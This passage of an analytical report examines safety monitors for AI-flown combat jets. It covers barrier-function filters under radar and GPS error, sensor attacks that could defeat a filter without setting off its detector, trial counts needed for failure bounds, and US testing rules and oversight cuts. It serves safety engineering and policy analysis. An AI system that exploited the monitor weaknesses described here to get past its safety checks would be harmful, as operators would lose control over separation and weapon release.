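Suppose the rule is still 1,000 feet, but the track can be wrong by up to 250 metres, or 820 feet, as in the earlier radar example. When the track shows 1,000 feet, the true distance could be as little as 180 feet. To guarantee 1,000 feet, the filter has to enforce the limit at

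1,000 + 820 = 1,820 feet

The 250-metre figure came from an angle error at 50 km, and the same angle error causes an error of only a few metres at dogfighting distance. But an uncorrected delay of 0.8 seconds causes an error of about 250 metres at any range if the target is moving at 300 metres per second.

Under the AlphaDogfight damage formula, raising the minimum permitted distance from 1,000 to 1,820 feet would have cut the highest available damage rate in a gun attack from 0.80 to 0.47 per second, or about 41%.

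The track can also make the target look too close. A jet 2,640 feet away may appear to be at 1,820 feet, and the filter will then stop the attacker from getting any closer. The attack could therefore end anywhere between 1,000 and 2,640 feet, depending on the error at that moment. At 2,640 feet the simulated gun's damage rate was only 0.14. An opponent that knew about the rule could make itself appear closer than it was, so that the filter would keep attackers away.

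The extra 820 feet is almost no disadvantage against a single opponent twenty miles away. The disadvantage grows again if the aircraft meet, or if several fight close together.

Speed errors can also make the filter require too little braking. If the track in the worked example gives a closing speed of 250 feet per second instead of 300, the filter requires braking of only 10 feet per second squared instead of 20. Enlarging the distance limit by the position error alone doesn't correct for this.

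The example also assumed that the other jet would fly straight. In Have Leash, the leader flies a planned manoeuvre with bounded deviations, so the filter can reasonably predict its position. A hostile pilot follows no such plan. Over five seconds, a 5 g turn can move a jet about 2,000 feet from its predicted position. With another 820 feet for position error, 250 feet for a speed error of 50 feet per second, and the 1,000 feet of required separation, the predicted gap five seconds ahead would have to be about 4,100 feet. The attacker can open some of that distance by turning away, but a filter that required this gap would probably stop most gun attacks.

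Even with perfect sensors, a safety system cannot rule out every collision with a hostile aircraft, because a faster or better-placed opponent can deliberately fly into the jet. Any guarantee of separation in combat must therefore specify assumptions about the other pilot as well as about the sensor track.

### Barrier methods that allow for error

Researchers have developed versions of the barrier condition for uncertain measurements. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced one of them, and Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, combined it with backup manoeuvres and tested it on a real vehicle. In simplified notation, their condition is

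*ḣ*(*x̂*, *u*) − *ε*(*A* + *B*‖*u*‖) ≥ −*α*(*h*(*x̂*))

The filter now uses the estimate *x̂* instead of the true state *x*. The number *ε* is the largest possible error in the estimate, and *A* and *B* reflect how much such an error could affect the calculation. The term *B*‖*u*‖ grows with the size of the command, because an error can also make the filter mispredict the effect of a strong command. With *ε* = 0, the condition reduces to the ordinary one.

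Cosner and colleagues tried this on a modified Segway that had to stop before a line two metres ahead. The Segway estimated its position with a camera, and the team set *ε* at 0.4 metres. With an ordinary filter, the real Segway crossed the line after 6.7 seconds while its estimated position stayed inside the limit. This is a small, physical version of the danger posed by a misleading track. With the robust filter, both the real and estimated positions stayed inside the limit.

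It worked because the team could measure the error. They compared the camera's estimates with measurements from a motion-capture system and the vehicle's wheel sensors, and used the results to choose an upper bound on the error. Test ranges can also measure the error of a fighter's sensors, by putting a recorder in a target aircraft. The resulting bound would cover only that target, those manoeuvres and the jamming that the testers thought to include.

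The method of van Wijk and colleagues also accounts for limits on the controls. It predicts the backup manoeuvre from the estimated state and surrounds the predicted path with an envelope large enough to contain the true path. If the whole envelope is safe, so is the aircraft, and they prove that a safe command will always exist. In a simulation, a rotating spacecraft broke its speed limit under the ordinary backup method but not under the new one. The proof requires bounded measurement noise and an estimator whose error has a known bound. It also assumes an accurate model of the motion, so the method would have to be extended to handle an opponent's unpredictable turns.

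*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) shows that small errors in the estimate leave the original safety limit intact. Beyond a threshold, the method guarantees only a looser limit, which for separation would mean letting the aircraft come closer. Designers can strengthen the protection by raising certain settings, but very high settings make the controls swing sharply in response to tiny changes in the estimate. Because a track is always changing slightly, a fighter with such settings might fly erratically even when nothing was wrong.

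All of these methods need a bound on sensor error, and radar errors have no natural one. If range errors follow a bell curve and engineers set the bound at three standard deviations, about one independent reading in 370 will still fall outside it. The ambiguous radar pulses described earlier can produce a range error of 15 km without any enemy action. A bound that covered this error would keep the jet more than 15 km from every other aircraft, so designers would have to detect and reject such readings instead of allowing for them.

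### Sensors under attack

An opponent can try to cause an error that the aircraft won't reject. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) warns that an attack on the sensors might disable a safety filter without setting off the detector meant to catch it. The paper offers a check that engineers can run before flight to find out whether the error bound for normal conditions also covers an attack. If it does, the robust methods still work. The result depends partly on the detector's sensitivity, since a less sensitive detector lets an attacker cause larger errors without being caught.

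Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, assume that any sensor might give false readings, but that only a limited number do. Their filter leaves out different combinations of sensors, works out which states are consistent with the rest, and looks for a command that is safe in all of those states. With eight readings, it has eight combinations to check if one reading may be false, and 28 if two may be. Tests on a real drone showed that the filter could keep the drone safe while the team fed it false sensor data.

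The approach needs enough good sensors to recover the state after ignoring the suspect ones. This is a serious problem for a fighter that follows an enemy with one radar and one infrared sensor. If the filter ignores the radar, it has only the enemy's direction. The enemy could be almost anywhere along a line, and requiring commands to be safe for every point on that line may rule out flying towards the enemy at all. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) addresses the related problem that a severe attack can leave more than one plausible state.

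Tan and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks leave no command that is certain to be safe. When this happened in their experiments, the drone received a command to stop in mid-air. A fighter can't do that, but it could turn away or climb. Either manoeuvre might take it towards an aircraft its sensors had missed.

### Limits on the aircraft itself and limits that involve others

How well a safety limit survives the move to real sensors therefore depends mainly on what the monitor has to know.

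| Limit | Information needed | Opponent's main way to interfere | Public flight evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altitude and g | The jet's own instruments | Few | Guardrails, with a human pilot |
| Geofence | The jet's own position | Jamming or faking GPS | Guardrails, with a human pilot |
| Separation | Position and motion of other aircraft | Jamming, deception, sudden turns | Dogfights in which the opponent shared its position |
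| Identification | What the other aircraft is and whose it is | Silence, false signals | None with an agent making the decision |
| Weapon release | A correct track and identification | All of the above | Real missile shots, with human approval |

Altitude and load limits are the easiest to defend, because the jet's pressure sensors and accelerometers don't rely on signals that an enemy could jam or fake. A geofence is somewhat more exposed. After thirty minutes without GPS, the inertial system in the earlier example could be wrong by about 740 metres (2,400 feet). This error grows at a roughly known rate, which an opponent can't increase by radio, so the monitor can move the geofence inwards to compensate. Faked GPS signals are more dangerous than missing ones, though a jet can compare them with its inertial position and reject any that suddenly disagree.

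The same kind of margin can keep the jet separated from a cooperative aircraft, but against a hostile one it may have to be so large that the jet can't fight at close range. A military user could reasonably accept more risk of collision in war than in training, but the barrier function would then no longer guarantee the original limit.

Extra distance can't compensate for errors in identification, because a track either belongs to an enemy or it doesn't. A monitor could block a shot unless the calculated probability that the target is hostile exceeds, say, 99.9%. But if a false track or a missing identification reply wrongly pushes that probability above the threshold, the monitor will apply the rule correctly and still let the jet fire at a friendly aircraft.

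### How much the human decision adds

The American rule that only a human may authorise a weapon release puts a person in charge of the last of these limits, but it doesn't help keep aircraft apart. At the 1,200 miles per hour at which the jets closed in 2023, they would cross the extra 820 feet of margin in less than half a second, far too little time for an operator watching a display in another aircraft to react.

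When identifying an aircraft, an operator who sees the same track as the agent can still notice that the aircraft is following a published route home, remember that a friendly strike is due back, or decide to wait. But the operator can't detect a 250-metre error in the track from the track alone, or tell that a missing reply came from a broken transponder. The safety pilot in Have Leash could catch a false position report by looking at the other jet. A remote operator needs an equivalent check, such as a second aircraft's radar or a camera image.

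Designers can help the operator judge each track by showing its age, its uncertainty, and which sensors and identification signals support it. A separate monitor could also block weapon release until a second source confirms the target, but this only helps if the sources fail independently.

Weapon release could also depend partly on limits that the jet can check for itself. Commanders could permit firing only inside an area they have cleared of friendly and civilian aircraft. A monitor could enforce that rule from the jet's own position, even if the track were false. The area would have to include everywhere the missile could fly, so for a long-range weapon it would be very large.

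## How much live testing is enough, and what official rules require

A safety monitor is small enough to analyse, but claims about a trained agent and how it reacts to a doubtful radar track must be based on trials. Simple arithmetic gives the minimum number of trials a claim needs, which is discouragingly high.

### What an unbroken run of successes proves

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

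*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The X-62A completed 27 intercepts with a real infrared sensor in 2026. If no attempt failed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 10.5%. An agent that failed one time in ten would still complete 27 in a row about 6% of the time.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, no failures | Trials needed, one failure | Flights needed, no failures, at 27 trials per eight flights |
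| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 9 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 89 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 888 |

DARPA's ACE programme made 21 flights in about ten months. At that pace, 89 flights would take three and a half years and 888 would take about 35 years.

Even 0.1% is a high rate for the worst mistakes. Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq on only about one in 20,000 sorties. To show by counting shootdowns alone that a new system does better, testers would need about 60,000 sorties without one, more than the coalition flew in the 30-day campaign. No test programme will fly that many, so the practical alternative is to measure the more common faults that can lead to a shootdown. If identification replies fail on one sortie in a hundred, a few hundred sorties will usually reveal the problem.

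### Why real trials are worth less

The formula assumes independent trials, but several intercepts on one flight share the same weather, sensor, target aircraft and crew. If all the trials on a flight always succeeded or failed together, eight flights would amount to eight trials and the bound would be 31%. The truth normally lies between the two extremes. With *m* trials per flight and a correlation *r* between them, a common approximation for the effective number is

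*n*ₑ = *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

With 27 trials over eight flights and *r* = 0.3, *n*ₑ is about 16, which gives a bound of about 17%.

Cooperative targets are a more serious problem, because a trial only supports claims about conditions like its own. If one wartime encounter in five involves jamming and none of the 27 trials did, the trials put no upper limit on the failure rate under jamming. The worst case for the overall failure rate is then 0.8 × 10.5% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 28%. More trials without jamming would reduce the first term but could not bring the total below 20%.

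Retraining also limits how many trials count as evidence for the current version of an agent. If engineers spread 27 trials evenly over nine successive versions, the last version has flown only three, and three successes rule out only failure rates above 63%. To count all 27, engineers must argue that the versions behave alike in the ways that matter. They can support that argument by feeding recorded sensor data to the old and new versions and comparing their commands. But the recording doesn't change in response to the new version's flying, so this comparison catches only differences in the first few moments. The simplest remedy is to freeze one version and start the count there, which is difficult for a developer that retrains every week.

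### How simulation can stretch live data

A simulator can supply thousands of extra runs, but testers first have to measure how far its results differ from those of real flights. They can't fly every combination of conditions, since six conditions with three settings each, such as range, altitude and the target's manoeuvre, already make 729. They can fly a few dozen, chosen so that the effect of each condition can be separated from the others. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) supports this method, called design of experiments, along with statistical comparison of a simulator's predictions with physical results. Some of the flights should cover conditions the trained agent tends to fly into, since training may have led it towards conditions that the simulator models wrongly. Some should also be flights whose data engineers haven't used to adjust the simulator, because a simulator will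 naturally match the data used to tune it.

Matched runs make the most of each flight. Testers fly a live run, then simulate it from the same starting conditions and record the difference. A combined estimate is

average of all simulated runs + average of (live − simulated) over the matched pairs

Suppose 10,000 simulated intercepts have an average closest distance of 1,500 feet, and in 27 matched pairs the live aircraft came 60 feet closer on average than the simulated one. The combined estimate of the live average is then 1,440 feet. If the closest distance has a standard deviation of 300 feet from run to run, but the live–simulated difference has a standard deviation of only 90 feet, the estimate has a standard error of about 18 feet. Reaching the same precision without the simulator would take about 290 live runs. The simulator improves precision only because its error is consistent from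 run to run. If the differences also had a standard deviation of 300 feet, the combined estimate would be no more precise than the average of the 27 live runs alone.

This works well for averages and poorly for rare failures. If the live and simulated aircraft both keep their distance in all 27 pairs, every pass-or-fail difference is zero, but the real aircraft could still fail where the simulated one succeeds in up to 10.5% of runs, by the same formula as before. Ten million more simulated runs would not change that figure. Recording the actual distance, rather than only whether it exceeded 1,000 feet, gives more information per flight, but estimating the probability of a very close pass from those distances requires assuming the shape of their distribution. Any assumption based on typical errors would be wrong for a radar that occasionally misreads the range by 15 km.

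Another approach counts each simulated run as a fraction of a live one. With 27 live successes and 10,000 simulated successes, weighting each simulated run at 1% of a live run gives a total of 127 trials and an upper bound of 2.3% on the failure rate. At 10%, the total is 1,027 and the bound falls to 0.3%. A weight of about 2.7% is just enough to claim a failure rate below 1%. The result therefore depends mostly on the weight an analyst picks. Matched runs can inform that choice, and testers should fix the weight before they see the results.

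### Electronic warfare, where live data are missing

All of these methods need live runs in the conditions being assessed. There may be no live runs against an enemy's jamming, in which case the correction term in the combined estimate is unknown. Using the correction from flights without jamming would assume that the simulator is as accurate with jamming as without it, which is the point in dispute.

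Several obstacles keep testers from collecting the data. A jammer strong enough to upset a fighter's GPS receiver or data link can also disturb airliners and phone networks far away, so testers need clearance for the frequencies, power and hours they use. Anyone within range can record what a radar or jammer transmits, so there is good reason not to use wartime settings in live tests. Modern missiles and radars also need more room than the test ranges have. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the same annual report, calls for more airspace and a larger, more varied set of radio emitters to represent a modern enemy.

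The chapter also calls for enough aircraft to play the enemy, each with an electronically steered radar fully integrated with a digital jammer, plus infrared sensors and data links. An agent trained for long-range combat should face opponents equipped like this, but the T-38 trainer in the 2026 infrared tests was far less well equipped.

Simulated threats can substitute for real ones, but they have to be validated too. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity* describes how its joint office with the Defense Intelligence Agency does this by assessing how far a stand-in may differ from the actual enemy system. The office uses intelligence reports, industry data and foreign equipment that the United States has acquired. In fiscal 2025 it finished 10 radio-frequency threat models, 10 infrared and optical ones, and more than 50 detailed models that can respond to jamming as the real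 system would. That ability to respond matters a great deal for testing an agent, because a fixed recording can't exploit the agent's habits.

The office's database lists about 3,380 threats, but the modelling backlog is smaller because many of them have older models or don't need one for air combat. Still, DOT&E acknowledges that rivals are developing weapons faster than the United States can develop validated, detailed models of them. Recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two validated threat models available for operational testing. The office is now also working on models of jammers that use AI, and these models may become outdated whenever the jammers learn something new.

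An official verdict can include the limits of the testing behind it, as it did for the F-15's new electronic warfare system. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared ‘Effective’* reports that DOT&E found the system effective "in the environment in which it was tested" and its full capability in modern combat unknown.

Testers can avoid part of this problem by adding errors to a real aircraft's track in flight and finding out how large the errors must be before the agent or its safety monitor fails. They don't have to predict what an enemy jammer would do to the track. They also transmit no jamming signals, so there is no spectrum or secrecy problem. The result is a claim such as "the jet keeps its distance as long as range errors stay below 300 feet". Intelligence analysts can then judge separately whether an enemy could cause a larger error. This method doesn't test the antenna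 or the signal processing, and it covers only the errors testers think of, but it produces live data where there would otherwise be none.

### The rules as they stand

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that testers try them in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. After a software change, testers must repeat tests to check that critical safety features still work. The directive doesn't set a number of trials or a maximum failure rate, so planners must choose both for each system.

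The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Once activated, these weapons can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, don't need this senior review. The Air Force's CCAs would probably count as semi-autonomous if only a human may decide to release their weapons.

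The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less clear than it looks for a fighter that relies on tracks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the directive gives "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as an example of a target group but doesn't specify how narrowly an operator has to define one. Suppose an operator selects four aircraft 50 km away. They cross paths with two others, and the tracking software swaps two of the tracks. The jet may fire at an aircraft that no one selected, while the records show a semi-autonomous weapon working as intended. The directive also sensibly forbids an uncrewed aircraft that has lost its link from choosing new targets with semi-autonomous weapons, but obeying that rule depends on the same tracks.

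In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. The deadline passed in September, and no new version was publicly known as of early December, so the 2023 text still appears to be in force.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine envisages AI starting actions while humans monitor them, and suggests that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both can be true, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine concerns future war. Still, a safety argument that relies on human approval depends on a policy that can change while the aircraft stays the same.

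In 2023 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing systems that use AI. In December 2024 the Department of Defense published a general policy, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, and a set of manuals under it that should help fill this gap. *DoD Manual 5000.101* gives procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and Manual 5000.102 covers the validation of simulations. An older instruction, 5000.61, governs how the whole department validates its models.

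Two Department of Defense guidebooks cover the earlier developmental testing. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) was published in February, and another for autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) followed in September. Both contain advice that programmes are not required to follow.

The 2024 manuals are still the latest public versions, but they may soon be replaced. In March 2026 DOT&E announced that it would "reexamine and overhaul" test policy and manuals to support faster acquisition. It also wants to use data from a system's whole life, including the manufacturer's own tests and early operations. This could be very helpful for testing an agent, because each source covers conditions that the others miss. But testers could also end up relying on a simulator and a weapon model from the company that trained the agent.

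Congress may write the directive's review process into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that would do this, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would also require records of the data and logic behind target selection, which investigators could use to replay a wrong decision, and set up a repository for failures and near misses. It would make DOT&E responsible for checking that these weapons work against adaptive adversaries. The Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds in the same year.

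### A smaller office to check the tests

The military services run their own operational tests, and DOT&E judges whether the tests were adequate. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office, saying it had redundant functions that the law didn't require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian positions before the order, 30 a month later and 45 by January 2026. The air warfare group fell from 14 positions to 4, then rose to 6.

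The number of programmes under the office's oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, because some had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. Even so, the office went from about three programmes per civilian position to nearly four. Its staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, some in unfamiliar fields. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) adds that they named electronic warfare as one of the gaps in expertise. This gap is the most serious one for AI-flown fighters, because electronic warfare is where testers have the least live data and depend most on an expert's judgement of the models.

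The cuts do not necessarily make every weapon more dangerous. Former officials told Defense One (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, 2025) that the office's second opinions might get worse without affecting safety. GAO reported a risk but did not identify a fielded weapon with a hidden fault. However, faults that testing missed may still be undiscovered, so the absence of a known case a year later is only weak evidence that the cuts have not affected safety.

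Outsiders also now have much less information about weapons testing. DOT&E took its annual reports off the public web in 2026, although the law requires it to publish them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A defence official said adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That concern has some merit, but the public learned of the 65 deficiencies in the F-35 simulator through these reports, and nobody has proposed another way to learn of similar problems in a simulator used for AI agents.

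No public audit of CCA testing is known. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 expensive programmes but does not assess the CCA individually. Its general findings are still relevant to any programme on a tight schedule. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that entered a fast-track acquisition route did so with immature technology. In February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only about 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on that route, and its staff worried that the services could use the route to avoid operational tests.

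### Field early or test first

Hegseth has described the new approach as accepting more acquisition risk "in order to decrease operational risk". In September 2026 he created Project Agincourt, which is to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare and try out a faster way of buying autonomous systems. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. A further memo about two months later set near-term deadlines for the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

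There is a good case for fielding early. If enemies change their equipment faster than testers can validate models of it, an aircraft that waits for complete validation will never enter service. Operators also collect data quickly. A hundred aircraft each flying three practice intercepts a week would reach 2,995 trials in about ten weeks. Well before the current push, the Defense Science Board (2024) recommended continuous testing that extends into training and operations. And with no crew on board, a failed test aircraft is mostly a financial loss. In April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off because its autopilot miscalculated the jet's weight and balance. Nobody was hurt, and the type was flying again within seven weeks. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, argues that test safety rules should account for this different risk to human life.

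The Air Force has started involving operators earlier. At Edwards, members of its Experimental Operations Unit, rather than engineers or test pilots, ran daily sorties with the YFQ-44A, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators*. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* describes the aircraft's later use in a multi-day exercise at Creech Air Force Base, under a faster operational test process.

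People who want operational testing to come first point out that someone bears the consequences of whatever the test missed. Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter to Hegseth that cited GAO's audit and called the cuts to DOT&E "costly and reckless". Manufacturers had built more than 900 F-35s before the aircraft's operational trials ended, so any fault those trials found was already in 900 aircraft. An AI agent is easier to correct because a new version is only a file, but widening a radar's field of view or adding a missing second sensor means changing the hardware on each aircraft.

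The Patriot record also suggests that forces don't learn automatically from use, since exercises had repeatedly exposed the identification problem without leading to a lasting fix. In peacetime, a hundred aircraft practising every week would gather thousands of trials in easy conditions but almost none in the hardest, because they won't meet an enemy jammer.

The two sides are partly arguing about different failures. Early use looks like the better choice for flight control, formation flying and unarmed practice intercepts, because mistakes are visible, a safety monitor using run-time assurance can contain many of them, and more flying produces the missing data. A mistake in identification or weapon release may not be visible until a missile is heading for a friendly aircraft, so the services should have operational test results before arming the jets for anything beyond a cleared range.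 Early use should also come with a frozen software version, recorders in the target aircraft and a duty to report near misses, because without them the extra flying hours add little evidence.

### A model safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. For an uncrewed jet whose agent flies intercepts beyond visual range and proposes shots for a human operator to approve one by one, the argument needs at least seven claims. In the table, "fresh" means the claim needs new evidence once the part named at the top of the column changes from simulated to real. "Handling" means testers need only check how the extra weight and drag affect the jet.

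| Claim | Aircraft | Sensor | Enemy jamming | Missile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The jet stays above its altitude floor and within its load limits | Fresh | Handling | – | Handling |
| 2. It stays inside its geofence | Fresh | Handling | Fresh | Handling |
| 3. It keeps a minimum distance from other aircraft, under stated assumptions about how they fly | Fresh | Fresh | Fresh | Handling |
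| 4. Track errors stay within the bound that the safety monitor assumes, or the monitor rejects the track | Fresh | Fresh | Fresh | – |
| 5. The operator sees the target's correct identity, or a clear warning of doubt | – | Fresh | Fresh | – |
| 6. No weapon leaves the jet without the operator's approval | Fresh | – | Fresh | Fresh |
| 7. A released missile hits the approved target or comes down harmlessly in a cleared area | Fresh | Fresh | Fresh | Fresh |

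The claims need different kinds of evidence. Claims 1 and 2 can rest on analysis of the monitor, plus flights in which someone tries to break the limits. Claim 6 concerns ordinary software and switches, so engineers can test it thousands of times on the ground while cutting the link and corrupting messages. This makes it one of the few claims for which a bound of 0.1% is easy to establish.

For claim 4, testers need a recorder in the target aircraft and enough flights to see rare large errors as well as the usual small ones. Claim 3 depends on claim 4, because if the error bound turns out to be 820 feet instead of 300, the monitor must keep a larger distance and testers must fly the separation trials again.

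Claim 5 is the hardest to support. Testers would have to include friendly aircraft with broken transponders, civilian traffic, merged tracks and deliberate deception, and measure how often operators who don't know a test case is coming approve the wrong target. Five hundred approvals of a lone drone on a quiet range would provide little evidence for it. Claim 7 needs real launches, but a few instrumented ones can provide a lot of evidence if engineers use them as matched runs to check the missile model.

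The table has no column for retraining the agent because retraining doesn't change the hardware. Claims 1, 2 and 6 should still hold after retraining, provided that the monitor and the release switch don't depend on the agent. The other claims may not, because a new version might turn the nose away from the target more often, which makes the tracks worse, or fire from ranges at which nobody has checked the missile model. The safety case should therefore specify the version it covers and the events that suspend it, such as a new agent, a sensor update, an enemy jammer outside the assumed limits, or a near miss that the argument had ruled out.
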